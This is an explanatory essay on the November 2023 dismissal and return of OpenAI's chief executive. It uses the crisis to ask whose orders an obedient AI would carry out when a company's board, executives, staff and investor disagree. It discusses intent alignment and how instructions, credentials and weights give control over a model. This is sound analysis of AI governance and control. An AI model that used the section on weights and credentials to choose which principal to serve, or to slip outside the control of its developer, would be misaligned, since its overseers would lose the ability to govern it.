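# The November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the question of whom an obedient AI would serve

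## What it means for an AI to obey a company

OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. On the night of 21 to 22 November the two sides agreed that he would return, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

During those five days, four parties could each claim, with some reason, to be OpenAI, and they wanted different things. The board, which described its nonprofit as "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" in the dismissal notice (OpenAI, 2023), wanted a new chief executive. Altman, who had run the company from day to day and given the staff their orders, wanted his job back. The employees wrote that they had "developed the best models" in a letter that appears in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*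 (2023), and nearly all of them threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft supplied hardware and had pledged as much as $13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed Altman whether he worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft.

Microsoft's claim differed from the others, because Nadella mostly argued that his company could manage without OpenAI. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said in 2023, as quoted by Windows Central, adding that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared. He had also told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". In May 2026, a lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing both companies, asked him about that line in court. Nadella answered that he had meant the technology, as Courthouse News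 reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. Because Microsoft was a defendant, he had reason to interpret his words narrowly, but that interpretation fits what he said about customers in 2023.

The four parties also overlapped. Ilya Sutskever was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, and he signed the staff letter against the board he sat on. The board appointed Mira Murati to replace Altman as chief executive on the Friday, then replaced her with Emmett Shear on the Sunday. On the Monday, Murati was among the employees who posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported.

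The crisis is evidence about institutions, particularly about what happens when the people with legal authority over a company and the people who do its work want opposite things. No AI model took a side in it, so for AI it serves as a thought experiment about whose orders an obedient AI at the company would have carried out.

### Intent alignment and its missing principal

*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), by the researcher Paul Christiano, defines this kind of obedience: an AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment". An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not that is good for others. A principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI, or an employee, should carry out.

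The definition concerns the AI's motive. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant can misunderstand an order, or know too little to foresee a side effect, and still be aligned. If the AI goes out to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, when H prefers oranges, Christiano still counts it as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. He would also expect it to consider asking first, and to weigh how much the fruit matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. The definition does not cover how to work out which course of action is right.

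The apples case depends on H being someone who has a preference and can answer a question about it. A company has preferences and gives answers only through people. While OpenAI's directors, executives and staff agreed, "OpenAI" could have replaced H, since an AI would have got much the same answer from any of them. From 17 November, the answer would have depended on whom it asked. An AI can resolve its uncertainty about fruit by asking H, but it can't resolve uncertainty about who H is in the same way, because it must first choose whom to ask, and that choice more or less decides the dispute.

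The definition also would not reveal that an AI had picked the wrong people to speak for the company. Two AIs could both sincerely try to do what OpenAI wants, one by following the board's resolution and the other by following Altman. They would undo each other's work, yet both would pass Christiano's test, because an honest mistake about what H wants does not count against an AI. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". He thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying" and considered clarifying what H wants to be part of the alignment problem. But the H in his post is simply an operator, and he did not discuss an operator whose members disagree.

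*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment means that an AI pursues its operator's goals, while social alignment means that it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system is directly aligned but socially misaligned because it keeps people on a social network, as its developer wished, while political polarization rises sharply.

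The OpenAI dispute falls under neither heading because it took place within the operator. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for the entity that creates, operates and controls an AI system, but they concede in a footnote that different entities could perform those tasks, which would complicate alignment. At OpenAI, the employees created the models, the executives operated the business, the board had legal control, and Microsoft provided hardware. This division was normal for the company, and it went unnoticed as long as everyone got along.

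Having the AI serve all four at once may not avoid the need to choose. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats "with whose values" as a question in its own right, and its list of principals includes companies and research labs alongside developers and system administrators, who are often the same companies' staff. It also argues that if "human values" means only what all individuals want, the set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. A company in dispute has the same problem. OpenAI's board and staff presumably agreed that ChatGPT should keep running, but they disagreed about the central question of who should be chief executive, so an AI that acted only on shared wishes would have had no instruction on it.

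The paper also describes pluralistic methods such as jury learning, which models several evaluators and preserves their judgments instead of averaging them. That could work well for an AI that gives advice, since it can report the disagreement. It is less helpful when the AI must either close Altman's account or leave it open.

### The right to decide and the ability to get it done

Companies had this problem long before AI. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In its opening example, which resembles the OpenAI case, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions below them propose.

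In their theory, who actually makes a decision depends on who has the information. Suppose the owners' committee of an apartment building has the right to decide about the boiler, but the caretaker inspects it. If the committee members take the time to understand the problem, they choose the repair they like best. Otherwise they approve whatever the caretaker proposes, because their own guess could turn out much worse. The caretaker makes most of the decisions about the boiler, even though the committee always keeps its right to overrule him.

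Aghion and Tirole give a simple model of this. The principal learns what she needs to know with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. The agent gets his way when he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If the committee understands the boiler one time in five and the caretaker nine times in ten, the committee's choice prevails 20% of the time and the caretaker's 72%. The other 8% of the time, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

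How much the principal loses from this depends on how closely her aims match the agent's. Let *B* be her gain from her favorite project and α, a number between 0 and 1, the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favorite. Her expected gain, before subtracting the effort of informing herself, is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With α at 0.9, the committee still gets about 85% of the best possible result, and its members have little reason to notice who is deciding. With α at 0.5, it gets 56%. An organization can therefore have a gap between the right to decide and actual influence for years without harm, until the parties' aims diverge.

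The gap widens when, for example, the principal has too much to oversee, decisions cannot wait, or several superiors must agree before they intervene. The agent may also prefer to withhold information from the principal. In the model, an agent gains from having a better-informed principal only if the principal's favorite project would benefit the agent enough to make up for losing the chance to pursue its own. When their aims are far apart, it would not, and the agent does better to keep quiet.

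That result bears on the reason the OpenAI directors gave for dismissing Altman. They said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors were complaining that they had formal authority but lacked the information to use it. This is the directors' own account of their motive, and they gave no details in the notice.

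In the OpenAI case, this distinction is between formal control, the legal right to decide under statute, bylaws or contract, and effective control, the ability to get a decision carried out. Effective control is somewhat broader than real authority in Aghion and Tirole's basic model, where the subordinate has no "exit option" because the superior's decisions never leave him worse off than doing nothing. They note that quitting naturally enters the model once the superior's favorite project can leave the subordinate much worse off. Information alone cannot explain the five-day crisis, because OpenAI's staff threatened to quit together.

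Aghion and Tirole also quote an older definition, by Herbert Simon, under which a worker accepts a boss's authority only while the orders stay inside an "area of acceptance". In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees reached the limit of theirs and threatened to leave for Microsoft. An intent-aligned AI would have no such limit toward whoever counted as its principal. It might warn the principal, or ask whether they were sure, but it would still aim to do what they wanted rather than threaten to leave.

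Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, brought the distinction between formal and real authority into AI research. A human worker arrives with their own wishes, so the employer has to supply incentives, whereas an AI's designer sets its goal, so in principle their goals match. But designers, they add, can almost never write down everything they care about, so the goal they write down differs from the one they have, and the conflict of interest returns. They apply the distinction to a human who has the *right* to intervene in what a machine does but may lack the *capacity*. When several people compete for control of one machine, the same test applies to each of them, and capacity becomes a fairly technical matter.

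### How instructions reach a model

A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers. During training, developers show the model examples, score its answers and adjust the weights until it usually behaves the way they prefer. Training is slow and expensive, and its effects carry over to every later copy of the model.

A second route is the standing instruction, a text that a company places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. It is a quick way to tell a model whom it works for. In the experiment in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), researchers told a chatbot that it handled customer service for an online shop and also represented the interests of a corporation, which was OpenAI in one version and the oil company Shell in another. The chatbot then had to choose a product for a customer with given preferences and a budget. One product suited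 the customer and another suited the corporation. The researchers used the text as a stand-in for training, and described the corporation's values at greater length than the customer's to reflect the effort that developers put into training a commercial model.

The third route is the live request, which is whatever the person at the keyboard asks for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of Claude, a model made by Anthropic. One is told to book a flight to Istanbul, and the other is told that the flight should go to Copenhagen. Their weights are identical, but it is still hard to tell whether they would cooperate or compete. "OpenAI's AI" could likewise have been many copies with different tasks. One might have drafted the board's statements while another drafted Altman's replies, each intent-aligned with the person typing.

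When instructions conflict, the outcome depends a good deal on training, because a model learns there how far to follow a standing instruction when a live request contradicts it. All three routes require access. Credentials are the accounts and keys that let a person run, instruct, change or shut down a company's AI systems. An ordinary account is enough to make a live request, but rewriting the standing instructions or starting a training run takes permissions that a company would give to far fewer people. The weights matter even more than the credentials, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model elsewhere, write new standing instructions and retrain it without a password from the company that made it.

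A vote of the directors does not reach an AI by any of these routes on its own. Suppose an AI had been managing OpenAI's internal accounts on 17 November, under a standing instruction to follow the chief executive, identified as Sam Altman. After the vote replaced him with Murati, the AI would have kept taking his orders until someone with the right credentials entered her name, or until it learned of the vote some other way and concluded that the directors were entitled to hold it.

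## Who held which powers at OpenAI before November 2023

The directors' right to hold that vote came from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and bylaws. OpenAI, Inc. began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its certificate ruled out private gain. It had no stock, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. The bylaws followed in January 2016 and are included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general. They placed all the corporation's activities under the ultimate direction of the board. They also made the directors the corporation's only members, and only members could elect directors, remove them or change the bylaws. As a result, only the directors could choose their colleagues and successors.

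### From a charity to a capped-profit company

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, later the company's president, appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate. Musk, a co-founder and one of the largest donors, wanted to attach OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, 2026), a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit, lists these among the undisputed facts. Musk left the board in February 2018, and in March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP.

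The subsidiary was a capped-profit company. Investors could receive returns up to a limit agreed in advance, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the limit for first-round investors at 100 times their investment. The overall cap was "north of $250 billion", according to OpenAI testimony quoted in the ruling, and the nonprofit would receive no share of the excess until investors had reached that cap. In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". Her email is one of more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed before the trial. The documents are a partial record because Musk's side selected them to support his case.

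The nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

Under its charter, OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity (Fortune, 2023). A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest. In an ordinary company, shareholders who think the directors have neglected their interests can replace them or go to court. Humanity can do neither, so the directors had a great deal of discretion over what the duty required. Humanity also couldn't give OpenAI instructions, so any instructions on its behalf would have to come from the board.

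After OpenAI created the subsidiary, the nonprofit kept little besides its board and its legal rights. OpenAI transferred all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the subsidiary, according to testimony cited in the ruling. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that the subsidiary had "most" of the staff.

By 2023 those rights ran through several companies. *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, describes the contracts in force at the time. The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the capped-profit business and controlled its strategic direction and day-to-day operation. Someone could own a large share of OpenAI's profits without any right to run it. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains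 that a holding company for the nonprofit, employees and investors owned most of the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, and that Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

The board thus had a clear legal chain of authority over the business, ending with the executives and employees who had to carry out its orders.

In February 2022, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort". One objective was to end the nonprofit's formal control, to reduce the legal risk that arises when a charity's assets benefit private parties. The nonprofit still controlled OpenAI in November 2023.

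### Four votes out of six

The bylaws set different procedures for removing a director and dismissing the chief executive. The directors, acting as members, could remove a director with or without cause. A majority could do so by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. To dismiss an officer, such as the chief executive, they had to act as a board, which required either a meeting or the written consent of every director. A special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to each director if the notice was given by telephone or electronic message.

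Altman was a director as well as the chief executive, so he would normally have had two days' notice of a meeting to dismiss him. But a majority could avoid giving him notice by first removing him, and any director who supported him, from the board. The remaining directors, all in agreement, could then dismiss him as chief executive by unanimous written consent. Under the 2016 text, they could do all of this without telling him in advance.

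That text may not have been in force in 2023. It limits the board to seven directors, but OpenAI named eight in its March 2019 announcement, so the directors had presumably amended it at least once.

The number of signatures needed depended on the size of the board, which shrank in 2023 when three directors left: Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, who had worked for Musk; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Of the six who remained, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held senior jobs at OpenAI. The other three did not work there. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center.

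Dismissing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so the three outside directors needed one of the executives to join them, and Sutskever did. If Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had not resigned that year, a majority would have been five, and the same four votes would have been one short. Whether the board could use this apparent safeguard for the mission therefore depended on those resignations and on the vote of one company employee.

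### What Microsoft's $13 billion bought

Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The contracts capped its returns on these investments at $20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion respectively, and the last cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The initial caps add up to $92 billion. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave its board the same figure as the projected return in January 2023, according to GeekWire's account of Nadella's testimony at the trial. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

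An investor of this size would normally expect a seat on the board. Venture capital firms usually insist on one, and control of the board lets them influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, as Fan and Nguyen explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). Microsoft had no seat in November 2023. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the nonprofit, but it never used that right, and the 2023 agreements no longer included it.

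A Microsoft director could not have blocked the dismissal, since the four directors who voted for it would still have been a majority on a board of seven. But a Microsoft director would have attended ordinary board meetings and might have noticed that relations with Altman were going badly. Microsoft had no seat, and it learned of the dismissal less than an hour before the public did.

Microsoft did have a veto over some other decisions. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the exhibits, "Major Decisions" required approval from a majority of the limited partners. These decisions included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The limited partners were investors and employees, with votes in proportion to the money each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it could block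 any of these decisions by itself.

GeekWire's examples do not include the choice of chief executive. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the partnership, testified that his company had "zero voting rights", but confirmed that its approval rights covered OpenAI's later conversion into a different kind of company. The two statements are compatible if he meant votes on how to run OpenAI. An investor can use a veto over a merger to stop one, but not to remove a director or reinstate a chief executive.

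Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology grew with each round of investment. In 2019 it received an exclusive license to commercialize one model for one year. By 2023 it had an exclusive license to OpenAI's intellectual property in general, although OpenAI kept the same rights and the license excluded some technology.

It is harder to establish whether the license included the model weights. If Microsoft had the weights and the right to use them, it could have kept running the models whatever OpenAI's board or staff decided. The Competition and Markets Authority's decision mentions that OpenAI had to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but the regulator redacted the list from the published version at the companies' request. Nadella testified that he had wanted to ensure access to the intellectual property because Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". His testimony and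 his 2023 claim that Microsoft had all the rights and all the capability suggest that it could use the weights in some form, but they don't establish that its engineers had copies they could freely retrain.

OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, so the weights of the models it offered to the public were on Microsoft's machines. Hosting the weights would not alone have entitled Microsoft to use them, but Microsoft would have had little technical difficulty switching the machines off.

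OpenAI kept exclusive rights to intellectual property relating to AGI, and the nonprofit's board had the power to determine when OpenAI had attained AGI. Accounts differ on how that determination would have affected Microsoft. TechRepublic reports that Microsoft's existing licenses would have ended. GeekWire reports that Microsoft would have lost access to future models, so it could presumably have kept the ones it already had. The regulator describes a license that excludes AGI, which fits GeekWire's version somewhat better.

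In both versions, a board with no money of its own could greatly reduce the value of a $13 billion investment by a vote. This was probably the board's strongest right against Microsoft, but it would have been hard to use because the directors would have had to judge what OpenAI's newest model could do, and they depended on the people who had built it for that. The exclusion was also irrelevant to a dispute over who should be chief executive.

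Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing was more immediately useful. Under the 2023 agreements, OpenAI had to buy time on a series of supercomputers that Microsoft built, and Microsoft was also the exclusive supplier of its other computing. OpenAI decided what research to pursue and which models to develop, but it could not train or sell those models without Microsoft's machines. The Competition and Markets Authority found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI.

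The regulator distinguished "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. That conclusion concerns OpenAI's commercial policy in early 2025. By then OpenAI had other investors and could buy some of its computing elsewhere, whereas in November 2023 it depended more heavily on Microsoft.

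The companies' statements to the regulator may reflect their interests. Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. This suited Microsoft, because the regulator had run out of time to investigate the original investment and could act only if Microsoft's influence had since grown into control. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it made a further submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The details are redacted. By then OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft, so it had a reason to describe Microsoft as powerful.

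### What the directors could see

The bylaws let every director examine the corporation's books and records for a purpose related to the job. They also protected directors who relied in good faith on information from its officers and employees, but neither rule is much help to a director who does not know there is something to ask about.

The nonprofit does not seem to have had staff who could have gathered information for the directors. According to GeekWire, Nadella acknowledged under cross-examination that he was not aware of any full-time employees there before March 2026. He was speaking about an organization other than his own and could have been wrong, but his answer is consistent with the transfer of employees in 2019.

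The best-known example of the board's ignorance is the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner and McCauley testified that they received no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner was less surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", but she thought it showed that OpenAI had inadequate processes for decisions that materially affected its mission. Daily Journal reported that in her video deposition, which Musk's lawyers played to the jury in May 2026, Toner presented the launch as part of a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight.

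Altman described the ChatGPT launch differently, calling it a "research preview" that used existing technology and saying that the board had been talking about a chat product for months. He acknowledged that he had probably not emailed the directors about this particular release.

The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether the release was important enough to need the board's attention. Altman's view has some merit. Few companies ask their directors to approve a trial version of a product whose general idea they have already discussed, and it was hard to foresee that this one would reach 100 million users within two months. But OpenAI's directors had an unusual duty, and OpenAI had given them control for decisions such as the public release of a powerful AI system. Saying that "the board" learned of the launch from Twitter also slightly exaggerates. Altman,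 Brockman and Sutskever were directors too, and as executives they presumably knew, so the directors left uninformed were those who did not work at OpenAI.

The trial did not resolve any of this, including whether Altman had kept the board properly informed. The jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

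The outside directors also did not operate any of OpenAI's systems. Employees of the capped-profit company ran them on Microsoft's computers. The bylaws gave directors the right to inspect records but no accounts or keys. Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only Sutskever worked at the company, so any direct access they had to the models probably depended on him.

### The chief executive and the staff

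Altman spoke publicly about the board's power over him five months before it used that power. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2023), an interview at a San Francisco conference on 22 June 2023, Emily Chang asked him why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he answered. He explained that he had no super-voting shares and said, as Fast Company Middle East printed it, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine quoted him as adding that the board needed, over time, "to be democratised to include all of humanity". Robison (2023) reported that he also said at the event that his lack of equity in OpenAI did not bother him because he already had enough money.

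This was legally correct. Altman owned no shares that could protect him, and the bylaws made the chief executive's authority subject to the board. When the subject came up again at Davos in January 2024, he said, "The board did that", according to Fortune (2024). But he had cited the board's power to dismiss him as a reason the public need not rely on him personally, and that argument held only if the power also worked in practice.

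Altman and Microsoft often made everyday business decisions without any visible involvement from the board. In January 2023, Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked, "any preference on when we do it?" Nadella replied that sooner was best, and the subscription went on sale on 1 February. Mira Murati, then a senior executive under Altman, testified that he had told her a revenue target of $100 million for 2022 was important for securing Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales staff in response. None of this breached the bylaws, which left the chief executive to run the business. So by November 2023, the staff were used to receiving their goals from Altman, and Microsoft was used to dealing with him.

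The employees trained the models and kept them running, but had no say in choosing directors. They held capped financial stakes in the company and, like the investors, had agreed in writing that the charter came before those stakes. The staff had grown from about 100 in early 2019 to roughly 750.

The table compares the four parties just before the dismissal. The entries on technical access are inferences from who operated and hosted the systems, because the public documents do not list who held which credentials.

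| | Legal right | Information | Money | Labor | Technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The board** | Could remove directors and the chief executive, direct the company through its manager, and declare AGI | Could inspect records; outside directors relied on executives for news | Nonprofit's claim on profits above very high caps | No known full-time staff at the nonprofit | Little or none, apart from Sutskever |
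| **Altman** | Ran the business, subject to the board; one of six directors | Knew the business and dealt directly with Microsoft | No equity; led the fundraising | Directed the staff | Through the staff |
| **The employees** | No vote for directors; free to resign | Knew the models in most detail | Capped stakes | About 750 people who built and ran the models | Operated the systems every day |
| **Microsoft** | Veto over "Major Decisions"; exclusive license without AGI; no director | Regular contact with executives; some disclosure rights, details redacted | About $13 billion committed | Its own engineers | Hosted the models and supplied the computing; rights to the weights unconfirmed |

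## 16 to 19 November 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive and loses the executives

The outside directors depended on OpenAI's executives for information, and two executives turned them against Altman. Sutskever brought them the complaint, and most of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until directors left in 2023 and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He took his concerns to Toner and then to the other outside directors. He was asked for screenshots, but could not remember whether the request came from D'Angelo or from all three outside directors.

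### The case against Altman

Sutskever testified in his deposition that his memo was 52 pages long (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages. The two counts may cover different sets of papers, since Sutskever also wrote a memo criticizing Brockman. On the first page of the 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

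Some of the allegations concerned reviews by the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft, which examined new models before release. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. He also did not tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes both episodes. Altman also told Murati that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked her under oath whether she believed he had told the truth, she answered "no".

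The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which held $175 million. Another dispute began in October 2023, when Toner published a paper that praised Anthropic, a competitor, for delaying a product. Altman reprimanded her, and then told other directors that McCauley wanted her off the board. McCauley said this was "absolutely false". This account comes from a New York Times reconstruction based on more than 25 interviews, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that Altman remembered the conversations quite differently. Sutskever was also annoyed with Toner. He thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish such a paper, and at one point he supported asking her to leave.

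In video testimony quoted by Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candor and to "his resistance of board oversight". She said there was "no one single cause". McCauley testified that others in the company had begun to copy Altman, which produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit".

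Murati's complaints were older and mostly about management. In September 2022 she wrote a list of them, apparently for Altman, saying that constant panic about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". She testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

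At the trial in May 2026, Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, and he attributed the conflict to "misunderstandings" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He testified that he had held the fund temporarily because he was the only executive without equity in OpenAI and anyone else's ownership would have had bad tax consequences. He said he never received any money from it.

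This reply works better against single episodes than against the whole list. A busy chief executive could easily forget to mention a fund or misreport one committee decision. The chief scientist, the chief technology officer and the outside directors are less likely to have all misunderstood him, on different subjects, over more than a year. But they were not independent witnesses. Murati was the source of most of Sutskever's screenshots, and Sutskever repeated some of her second-hand stories without checking them. He did not speak to the lawyer whom Altman had supposedly misquoted, or to most of the other people the memo named. "It didn't occur to me," he said in the deposition, adding that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

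Toner testified that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side and that the board did not pull their personnel files, according to courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The board may well have been right about Altman, but it had no finished investigation to show doubtful employees. Its complaint also concerned a pattern of behavior, which is harder to explain quickly than a single theft or forged document.

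Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave his colleagues a different explanation in a 19 November email that later became a trial exhibit and that *Why Sam Altman was fired* reprints in full. He attributed the crisis to two grievances of Sutskever's: researchers resented that computer chips went to products like ChatGPT, and Altman had promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who used to work for Sutskever, to lead the main research on new models. Scott thought the outside directors were too inexperienced to see that firing Altman would make their problems worse.

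Scott wrote his account two days after the dismissal, for a company with billions of dollars at stake, and called it only "our best understanding". The rivalry was real, though. Sutskever's memo described it and complained that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. The rivalry could explain why Sutskever wanted Altman gone, but it is a weaker explanation for the other three directors' votes, because they had no research budget to defend.

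Safety mattered to the directors' case mainly because they could not trust what Altman told them about safety reviews. Sutskever also linked Altman's conduct to safety at the trial, saying that conduct like his was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The evidence does not really support the popular theory that directors afraid of AI fired Altman to slow it down. Murati called her concerns "completely management related".

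### The vote and the first orders

On the afternoon of Thursday, 16 November, the four directors held a 15-minute video call from Washington, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and voted one by one to dismiss Altman. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), all four then signed a document that ended his employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They moved quickly and in secret because they feared Altman would rally his allies if he found out. The bylaws allowed them to do this without anyone else's consent.

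Murati was the first person outside the board to receive its instructions. By Scott's timeline, the board told her late on Thursday night what it was going to do. It was counting on her to calm the employees while it looked for a permanent chief executive, according to Hagey (quoted in Reece, 2025). Murati accepted the post of interim chief executive, and the board announced her appointment the next day, but she did not calm the employees.

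The directors had made that task harder. They felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati, so they could not tell the staff that she, the new chief executive, shared their doubts about Altman. *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Hagey's reporting, says they did not even tell Murati why they had dismissed Altman when they asked her to take over. Mowshowitz points out that protecting a source is no reason to withhold the explanation from her. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said publicly about the dismissal. In later testimony, covered by WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever called the legal advice "not very good" in substance and the process rushed.

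Microsoft learned of the dismissal from Murati on Friday morning. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a summary from that month, puts the briefing shortly after Altman learned he had been dismissed, but Scott wrote in an email that Murati called him and Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told. Scott's account is probably more accurate, since he took the call and wrote about it two days later. He wrote that Murati sounded "like she had been run over by a truck". Nadella asked her for the board's reasoning, but she had none to give. He then telephoned D'Angelo and asked whether Altman had done anything nefarious. D'Angelo said no, and otherwise spoke in generalities.

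At noon Pacific time, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, where he was attending a Formula One race. He expected only Sutskever, but the three outside directors were also on the call. Sutskever told him he was fired and the news would be out very soon. The directors would say only that he had not been consistently candid. Altman testified at trial that he had warned them a blog post would cause chaos: "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." They answered that it was too late to stop (Lopatto and Field, 2026, live coverage).

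The directors also asked Altman to support Murati, and he said he would, but he changed his mind within hours. Two friends, Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky and investor Ron Conway, urged him to fight rather than start a new company.

Other orders took effect at once. The notice of dismissal appeared on OpenAI's website, and Altman quickly lost access to his email and company devices, as BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported. Presumably an employee shut him out, since the outside directors did not run OpenAI's systems. If the administrators had refused, Altman would have kept his accounts and stayed in the company's internal channels after his dismissal.

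### Friday afternoon

The board removed Brockman as a director and chairman, and announced that he "will remain in his role at the company, reporting to the CEO". It needed his cooperation only to keep him as an employee, and by Scott's account he had never agreed to stay. Within hours he wrote to the staff, "based on today's news, i quit", and then posted the message publicly, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported.

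At two o'clock OpenAI held a meeting for all its employees, whom Scott described as rattled. Most senior managers had learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. That afternoon, about 15 executives crowded into a conference room in San Francisco for a call with the directors. The directors said that Altman had lied to them and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons, and one employee shouted, "This is a coup."

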